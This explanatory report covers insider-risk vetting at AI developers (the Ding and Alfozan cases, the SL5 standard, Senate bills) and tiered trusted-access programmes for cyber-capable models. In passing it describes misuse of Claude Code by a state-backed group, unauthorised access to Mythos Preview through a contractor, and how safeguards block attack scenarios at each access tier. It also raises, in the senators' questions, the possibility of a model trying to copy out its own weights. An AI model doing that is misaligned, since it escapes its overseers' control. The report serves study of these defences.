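# Security vetting of AI developers' staff and of access to dangerous AI capabilities, and the risk of unjustified exclusion

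## What is security vetting, and why has it come to AI?

Security vetting means checking a person or organisation, before and during access to something sensitive, to judge whether to trust them with it. Governments have long vetted the people who handle their secrets. Investigators look into an applicant's life, and an official then decides whether to grant, refuse or withdraw access, a step called adjudication. Successful applicants receive a security clearance, which allows them to see classified information.

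AI developers now have to decide who may work on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, and who may use those of its abilities that could serve a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon. Governments have begun to intervene in these decisions too, as the United States did with an export directive in June 2026. In both decisions, a lax check can let in a thief or an attacker, while a crude one can shut out people about whom nobody knows anything bad.

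### What access exposes

The most obvious thing to steal from an AI company is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model where the developer can neither monitor nor stop it. Because weights are large files, a company can help protect them by limiting how much data leaves its network. Research methods are harder to guard because some are short enough for an engineer to memorize. According to Techzine's article *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in March 2025 that foreign spies mainly want algorithmic knowledge, which may amount to only a few lines of code.

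Staff can also reach models that the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting these internal models, describes versions without safeguards, which companies keep for safety tests, and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. Others have had extra training on biological data to test how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands. Access to these models adds to insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, deliberately or not. The essay puts the leading companies' defences at about level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. That level should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, but not a determined state. It is less clear whether it would stop an insider who works for a state.

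With users, the concern is the skills a model can give them. Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability, because the same flaw can be repaired or used to break in, and a defender and an attacker may send the model the same request. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly thirty targets. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 144*. Biological knowledge is also dual-use, and defence is slower because detection and countermeasures take longer to develop against a disease than against a piece of code.

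Some developers have responded with trusted access programmes, which give approved users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI, for example, has offered vetted defenders GPT-5.5 Cyber through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It trained this version mainly to be more permissive on security work. Such programmes depend on sound judgement about who counts as a defender.

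### Identity, pressure and intent

Vetting tends to treat three questions as one: who someone is, whether anyone could pressure or bribe them, and what they intend. Evidence about one may have little to do with the others.

Identity is the easiest thing to vet. North Korea has used remote technology workers to raise money covertly for its weapons programmes. In mid-2025, US agents arrested a New Jersey man and searched stashes of laptops across 16 states in a crackdown on the practice, as The Daily Cyber & Tech Digest noted in *FBI arrests man in North Korean tech-worker probe across 16 states*. Checking documents and meeting applicants in person are fairly effective against false identities.

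Identity checks do not catch a person who is who they claim to be but has taken a bribe. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships for Twitter in the Middle East and North Africa. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) reports that he received a watch he valued at $42,000 and two payments of $100,000. In return, he looked up private data on users who criticised the royal family. He was not Saudi, and The Chronicle's *Prosecutors block the pretrial release of Washington man accused of spying* gives his nationality as American and Lebanese. To catch this, an employer would have had to check his finances and contacts, and keep checking after hiring him.

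Intent is the hardest of the three to assess, because it can change and may leave no trace until the person acts. Institutions therefore use a proxy criterion, a trait that is easier to check, such as nationality. A passport is good evidence of who someone is, but much weaker evidence that a foreign state has leverage over them, and by itself almost no evidence of their intent.

### The cases behind the demand

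Linwei Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a lawful permanent resident in 2021. Prosecutors said he first transferred confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and last did so almost a year later. The files covered Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the discussions or his company. Prosecutors also alleged, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China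 promoting Zhisuan.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and found a former Google engineer guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In May a former CIA officer cited the case to the Senate Judiciary Committee, testifying that a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for China (Fox News, *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'*).

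Economic espionage, however, requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, found the evidence on that point insufficient and threw out all seven espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

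So a court has found theft but no adequate proof of service to the Chinese state. Chhabria has also described the theft itself differently at different times. His August ruling called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing less than two weeks later he described a "systematic, brazen effort".

According to prosecutors, Ding worked at Google for three years before he took anything, so a check at hiring would have found no theft. The uploads, the undeclared company and the borrowed badge came later, and only a check that continued during employment could have caught them. US export law would not have singled him out either. When a company in America shares controlled technology with a foreign person, the law counts this as exporting it to their home country, which is called a deemed export.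 But the law's definition of a foreign person excludes citizens, lawful permanent residents, and protected refugees and asylees, and Ding had become a permanent resident the year before the first upload.

Abdulrahman Alfozan has been accused, but not convicted, of planting an audio recorder at OpenAI. A Saudi citizen and US permanent resident since 2020, he joined the company as an engineer in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder behind the television in an executive conference room on or about 30 September 2026. It was hidden in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed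 him the same day.

*FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (Geo News, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Conversations in the room could still have revealed research, product plans and dealings with government. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argued that a rival can profit without stealing a model, by learning what a company is working on and with whom. Mint reported that she also described the foreign nationals on AI companies' staff as a danger in themselves, which is a much broader claim than one arrest can support.

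The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications. It does not charge him with theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). That headline presents his guilt as settled, but he has pleaded not guilty. He faces up to five years in prison.

This charge is fairly narrow, but prosecutors have presented many other details that sound worse. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), they say his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, sorted by date and subject, and his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet. A member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project, and he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.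 Prosecutors left the motive open in a filing described in AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, saying he may have wanted to enrich himself, or to help a foreign government, "or both".

His lawyers offer ordinary explanations for much of it. He had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November and was about to start parental leave, and the electronic devices at his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. The man who bought his family's plane tickets has been described in two ways, which can both be accurate but leave very different impressions. According to prosecutors, as CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), his wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in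 office denied bail* that the man who booked the flight was a naval officer and also the wife's brother-in-law.

In mid-November prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign state. Days later they argued that he had probably captured trade secrets. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), prosecutors moved the next day to return him to custody, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials, and were due to argue the motion on 3 December. His trial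 is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

A third incident involved no arrest. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited set of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional ability in cyberattack and defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached the model that same day through a third-party contractor's access. Neither background checks on Anthropic's own employees nor careful selection of Glasswing members would have prevented this, because vetting covers only the people an institution knows it has let in.

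### A suspicion about a group

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public warning about superintelligence. In a podcast interview with Patrick Bet-David some weeks later, he said, without offering evidence, that China already had spies inside both companies. He said he was 90 per cent sure and called for background checks on staff, as NDTV reported in *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, replied on social media that the claim seemed very irresponsible, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*.

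Coxon's statements were more careful than the headlines about them. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he named nobody, refused to stereotype people by Chinese nationality and said he wanted no witch hunt. But he did expect a ban on Chinese citizens, which he found a little sad "because they are my friends".

His belief is not eccentric. Amodei had said in 2025 that he assumed some spying on AI companies had already succeeded. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies, as Defense One reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). But Triolo also has a point, because a number about spies given without further detail casts suspicion on all researchers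 from China. By a count from the think tank MacroPolo, which UDN cites, they make up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States, slightly more than the 37 per cent who are American.

The two men can both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that the suspicion covers 1,000 employees, and that each has the same independent chance *p* of being a spy. If the chance of at least one spy among them, 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000, is 0.9, then *p* is about 0.0023, or one in 435. This is the base rate, the share of a screened group that has the trait in question. Someone who accepts Coxon's 90 per cent should therefore still think any given colleague in the group is about 99.8 per cent likely to be innocent. An employer who dismissed all 1,000 would on average remove two or three spies and about 997 false positives, harmless people whom a screen flags as a risk.

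Intelligence services do not recruit at random, and facts about a particular person can change these odds a great deal, as an undeclared company in China should. An individual assessment uses such facts to reach a decision based on a person's own conduct, contacts and circumstances. A categorical exclusion refuses everyone in a group without inquiring into the individual. American science has some experience of an approach between the two from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2018.

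The ban Coxon expects would be a categorical exclusion. Had Google applied one in 2019, it would have kept Ding out. The same rule would not have excluded Alfozan, who is Saudi, from OpenAI, or closed the contractor's route to Mythos Preview at Anthropic. It would also have excluded a large part of MacroPolo's 38 per cent, though not those who have since become American citizens. A state seeking an inside source could still have tried to bribe a citizen, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter.

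## How do AI developers screen their own staff?

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers and strategists, is working out how an AI company could reach level 5 of the RAND scale, two levels above where the leading companies are now. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes how such a company would treat an employee from hiring to departure. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The group published version 0.1 in March 2026 and revised the text on staff screening in June. The standard is a proposal, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some of it is far from current practice. They want a developer to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029.

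Suppose a company that follows the standard hires an engineer to look after the machines that hold its model weights.

### Hiring and access

The company rates the sensitivity of each job before it assesses the person. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of model weights. They depend on how much access the job gives to the company's most capable models and to the systems that protect them. The company reviews each rating every year and whenever the duties change. Two engineers in the same job therefore have the same level, regardless of their citizenship.

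Like everyone at the company, the engineer then fills in a disclosure packet called a "Private SF-86". The name comes from Standard Form 86, the questionnaire on which applicants for a US security clearance list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past homes. Government investigators can check the answers against official records, but a company can use only the sources legally open to private employers. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews the applicant and people who know them, to judge character and reliability. If the engineer starts work before the checks are complete, the company has to add other controls in the meantime.

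| Level | Checks and monitoring | Duties the employee accepts | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure packet, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality, acknowledgement of monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure packet, closer monitoring | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs | Between 18 and 13 months |
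| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the applicant and references | Also gives notice of travel and accepts dual authorisation | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, with intensive monitoring on protected systems | Also follows rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

Even after passing these checks, the engineer needs a second authorised person to approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this dual authorisation by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works alone. In the rooms where the protected systems run, two authorised people must be present at all times, and only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. A SenL-4 colleague or a visiting repair technician needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything they do.

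Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorisation partly on the grounds that private vetting is weak against a sophisticated opponent. If one person in 435 is a spy, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that two people picked at random are both spies is about one in 190,000. That figure overstates the protection, because a foreign service that has recruited one custodian will want to recruit the partner too, and a dishonest custodian may be able to fool an honest one. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the standard builds, suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

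The standard also assigns sensitivity levels to outside developers' staff. This extension is sensible because an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. However, vetting a contractor's employees helps only if the contractor also keeps its credentials safe.

### Monitoring, rescreening and departure

Once the engineer is at work, a team from security, human resources and the legal department looks for signs of trouble and can suspend access when it finds them. Human resources belongs on the team because, according to the government catalogue, lasting resentment and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. But many people resent an employer without stealing from it, and the catalogue also warns that searching personnel records for signs of resentment or conflict could raise serious privacy concerns.

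Rescreening repeats the background check. At intervals of 18 and 13 months respectively, a receptionist at SenL-1 and a weight custodian at SenL-5 would each be rescreened twice in three years. The main difference between levels is the depth of the check. Ding's uploads lasted almost a year, so with either interval a similar theft could begin after one rescreening and finish before the next. The standard therefore calls for an extra rescreening when monitoring turns up something worrying or when an employee moves to a more sensitive job.

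The duties that staff accept, such as reporting outside work, may be more useful than the schedule of repeat checks. A thief will not report his own second job, but a company that discovers it can act on the failure to report without having to prove theft. If Google had rated Ding's post at the equivalent of SenL-3, his undeclared company in China would have given it grounds to suspend his access.

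When an engineer leaves, the company can close their accounts but cannot take back what they know, so SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after employment. Thiergart and colleagues leave the details of these restrictions, and the criteria for adjudication, to a separate SenL Framework Document. Two companies following only the main text could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same applicant, such as one with a brother in the Chinese civil service.

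### Whether a company can vet well enough alone

The March text presents the five levels as the closest private companies can get to a government clearance, but acknowledges that this may not be close enough. By June this doubt had become more prominent. SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research and offers two ways to vet staff with unescorted access to the weights.

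One option is a formal partnership in which government agencies investigate and adjudicate under their existing powers. This would give the strongest assurance, but it depends on the government's willingness and perhaps a new law. The other is the SenL system, which a company can run by itself, though government information would improve it greatly. The June version of this control no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews, so both are best read as early design choices.

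Much of the difference between these routes is in what the investigator can find out. An employer can call an applicant's former manager, but it has no ordinary way to learn that the applicant's friend is a known intelligence officer.

Foreign applicants are harder to screen. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. "Equivalent" could mean asking everyone the same questions or being equally sure of the answers. An American company can ask a researcher who grew up in China the same questions as anyone else, but it may be unable to confirm an old address or a relative's job there, and its enquiries might alert the authorities it worries about. If the company insists on equal certainty, it will reject people merely because their records are out of reach, but if it accepts less, a foreign intelligence service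 could more easily place an agent on its staff.

The group also asks whether close monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of California and Illinois.

### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreign engineers and scientists around sensitive technology for decades. To help avoid making a deemed export without a licence, they usually write a technology control plan, which states who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the deemed export rule, looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan leaves most employees free to do their work and isolates the few tasks that need a licence or some other control.

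Khawam and Schnabel argued in July 2026, in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, that AI developers should adopt such plans with one large change, which is to log what employees type into internal models and what the models return. An aerospace company can identify its controlled drawings and log who opens them, but a language model can produce controlled information that was not in any file. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model will help with chemical weapons might receive an answer that counts as controlled technology, even if the law does not control the model itself. The logs would deter misuse, help to detect it, and give the company a record if it had to disclose a violation to the government.

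A log of this kind has an advantage over a background check because it records what a person did. It can also cover citizens as easily as foreigners. But somebody has to pick out the suspicious queries, and the routine queries of staff whose job is to ask a model about weapons will look suspicious too.

Khawam and Schnabel propose matching the vetting to each person's access, much as the SL5 standard does. Most staff would face only a check of immigration status and government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also have their foreign ties reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would judge them by criteria adapted from security clearances, including foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

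The review of foreign ties comes from a US arms-export rule under which nationality alone does not bar access. The test is whether someone has "substantive contacts": regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. This is closer to an individual assessment than a passport check would be. But anyone who phones their parents in one of those countries could count as having continuing contact with its nationals, so a company would have to look at what the contact consists of.

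Some jobs would still need a licence. The company applies separately for each foreign employee, submits a résumé, and keeps the person away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. The arms-export rules set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, and Khawam and Schnabel accept that developers may have to keep them out of certain weapons-related tests, but would not exclude them from frontier models in general.

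Export law does not cover everyone who could pose an insider risk, so a company that wrote its plan only to comply with that law could have left out both Ding and Alfozan, who were permanent residents. The SL5 levels apply to all staff and so address insider risk better, but they do not meet the legal duty that a control plan covers.

### What the developers disclose

It is harder to establish what AI companies do now. The SL5 standard acknowledges contributions from Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, but states that the people it acknowledges do not necessarily endorse its contents. Their help is not evidence that either company uses the five levels.

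The criminal cases show only parts of the companies' monitoring, such as Google's badge records and OpenAI's cameras. They show little about how Google and OpenAI checked Ding and Alfozan before hiring them, or what would have disqualified them.

The export directive of June 2026 restricted foreign persons' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, according to Just Security, and suspended access worldwide, including for its foreign employees. An employee's legal status is not enough to determine whether they can be trusted with model weights.

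Developers have some reason not to publish the checks they run, since a list would help an applicant who meant to evade them. That argument is weaker for totals, such as how many people can copy the weights or how many were refused access last year. Without such figures, an outsider cannot tell a company that restricts access to a few custodians from one that gives it to hundreds of researchers.

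### Pressure from Washington

On 29 April 2026 Republican senators Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks of Indiana asked for some of those figures in a letter to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Senator Banks's office published the letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators asked each company nine questions and requested written answers by 26 May, but did not ask the companies to make the answers public.

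The senators asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people can reach the weights directly or indirectly, and how that number has changed. They asked whether the company believes it can robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, and whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft. They also treated models as potential insiders, asking whether the company would report one that had tried to copy out its own weights.

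Two other questions concerned nationality. The senators wanted to know how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have access to the weights, and which jobs, if any, are closed to them. The reason they gave was that the Chinese state puts pressure on people through relatives and money in China. But the number of Chinese nationals on staff is a poor measure of that pressure. The question about closed jobs is also awkward to answer, because a company that replied "none" could expect criticism in Congress and one that supplied a list might face a discrimination complaint.

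The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October. These partnerships may include shared intelligence on threats, joint security research and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not define that last phrase, which could mean a quick search of government databases or a full investigation. It also does not specify whether the employee would have to agree.

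This is still the closest available option to the government route in the SL5 standard. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access, which would also ease the conflict with a California law that gives applicants a right to see certain background reports. But an employee could then lose a job for reasons that even the employer had not seen, and the memorandum itself creates no right that the employee could enforce against the government.

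Banks wanted the government to go further. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he wrote to the defence secretary and the White House budget director on 7 October. He accepted that leading AI companies have internal security programmes but argued that they cannot deal with the threat alone. He asked the Pentagon to find out what those programmes contain and where they fall short. He cited Ding's January conviction for economic espionage, which the trial judge had thrown out in August.

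A week earlier, on 29 September, Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would apply to a company that has or is seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from another company that did.

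The Senate bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would report their policies on vetting, insider risk and access controls when they bid for a contract, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they would also have to disclose who has access to the weights. They would have to report incidents such as a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovery, and serious flaws in a model or worrying behaviour by it within seven days of recognising the problem as material. These deadlines resemble those in an earlier bill from Senator Gillibrand, which her office summarised in June in *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026).

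Despite this paperwork, S. 5601 would not require anyone to vet an employee. A company with weak checks could comply by describing them accurately. The bill's guidance on reducing insider risk would be voluntary, so any pressure to improve would come from the Pentagon's ability to buy from other companies. The bill would not cover a developer without a large Pentagon contract, however capable its models. It might not cover Anthropic, which the Pentagon left out of its agreements with AI companies in May after a dispute over military use of Claude.

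The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and has not become law. Parts of it may instead pass in the annual defence authorisation act. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June would have the Pentagon issue similar voluntary guidance. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described a provision in the defence act that would make government AI contractors report potential insider threats. But Democrats won both chambers in November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defence act's future uncertain. If S. 5601 does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

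## How do developers decide who may use a dangerous capability?

AI developers know most of their customers only through their accounts and the requests they type, so the simplest defence against misuse is to filter those requests. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block whatever looks harmful.

Filtering suits requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make, such as one for ransomware. It works much worse for dual-use work, where defenders and attackers may send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". If 99 defenders and one attacker all send that sentence, a filter whose only input is that sentence must help all 100 or refuse all 100, however well it is trained. Asking for an explanation adds little,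 since the attacker can copy a defender's.

Biology has the same problem. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic released its general-use model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier then cut these diversions by about 85 per cent, which mainly helped people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. But the new classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, where harmless and dangerous questions are harder to tell apart, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development.

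Developers therefore also consider who is making the request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the answers that users with different levels of access received to the same requests. One request was for an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a flaw, in this case a known one in web software. GPT-5.5 refused on an ordinary account. It wrote the exploit for a vetted defender but would not run it against a live website. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and used it to break into a local test service. Attacking a live website is a crime unless the owner has given permission, and the wording of a request cannot prove that they have.

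### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic vets security customers through its Cyber Verification Program. It initially had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, while selected organisations used the more capable Mythos models through Project Glasswing. In October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes into one with three tiers.

Approved users get a model with the same capabilities but different safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, but only people in a trusted access programme can use Mythos.

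The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
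| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A researcher who applies alone for Defense Access shows an official photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must attest to security measures such as replacing, at least every seven days, the digital keys that connect its software to the model, which limits how long a stolen key can be used. From 15 December Anthropic will require stronger login protection and stop accepting these keys.

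Applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access have to show that they attack systems professionally and with permission. An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with no such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or report. A company's own red team, the employees who attack its systems to find weaknesses, has to name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

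Organisations applying for the upper two tiers must also attest that they run background checks. An approved red team can add colleagues up to its limit without a new application, so Anthropic relies on the customer to vet them. These checks have all the limitations of private vetting.

Specialized Access has the fewest blocks, and Anthropic reviews every new applicant together with the US government. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a fresh review for the models they already used. An electricity company must describe authorised work that the Red Team tier would block, because running a grid is not enough to qualify.

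Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and anything the user says is for a malicious purpose. In the Red Team tier, real-time blocks still apply to deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

Anthropic keeps checking users after approving them. By default, participants must let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and its staff review what the automated systems flag. But an organisation that already has a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally with no data retained. In those cases Anthropic is less likely to notice a dishonest employee, so the initial vetting matters more.

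Individuals cannot apply for the second tier on their own, even if they have reported serious flaws for ten years, whereas a two-person firm can apply a year after it registers. Anthropic may think an organisation is safer because it can control its devices and supervise its staff. It is reasonable to want those controls, but they are facts about the employer rather than the individual, and a skilled criminal can also register a company.

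### A test of the safeguards

Anthropic compared the access tiers by testing Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. At each access level, the model attempted every challenge five times, for a total of 50 trials. With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as Help Net Security reported.

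The model was the same throughout, so the rise from none to 34 came from the difference in safeguards. The 16 failures under Red Team Access reflect the limits of the model's skill. Under Defense Access, it finished every trial the safeguards didn't stop, which suggests that approval was the main obstacle there.

However, ten challenges are a small sample. Zero successes in 50 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6 per cent even if the trials were independent, and repeated attempts at the same challenge are not. Real attackers can also reword a request after each block and try again thousands of times. The benchmark consists of operations that look like attacks, so the 46 blocks do not measure how often Defense Access interrupts the ordinary defensive work it is meant for.

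The trials also provide no evidence about applicants, because Anthropic set the tier before each trial and nobody had to apply. A thief using an approved tester's account would have the same safeguards as the tester. The result does indicate how much each approval matters. An attacker who gets into the Red Team tier can use a model that completed 34 of these trials, while an honest tester left in the tier below has one that completed four.

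### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and in April set out to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the company promised to decide who got access using "objective criteria and methods", including strong identity checks, so that legitimate defenders of all sizes could benefit. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported in August that it had gained two tiers, Blue and Red.

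OpenAI's Blue access is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs, and its Red access is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI notes that some have Red access as an exception. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, protect the account with a physical security key and pass an identity check. Most of these conditions are objective, in that two reviewers should reach the same answer.

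Companies go through a longer process. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in an intake form and then goes through a business check by the verification company Persona. OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks" and decides whether the company may use Blue, Red or both. The document does not define suitability, but elsewhere OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem.

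That last factor is hard to reconcile with the promise to serve defenders of all sizes. The technician who protects a small town's water supply may be completely trustworthy but have little effect on the wider ecosystem. A large security vendor scores better because its work reaches more people. Favoring reach is a sensible way to ration a scarce product, but reach is not evidence that the vendor is safer.

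The difference between tiers also matters more for the newest models. OpenAI's Blue tier loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users face the same safeguards as the public. Anthropic, in contrast, includes its Mythos models in its lowest tier, but with tighter safeguards than in the higher tiers. OpenAI's most restricted model is GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026. To use it, a company needs Red approval and then a separate approval for that model.

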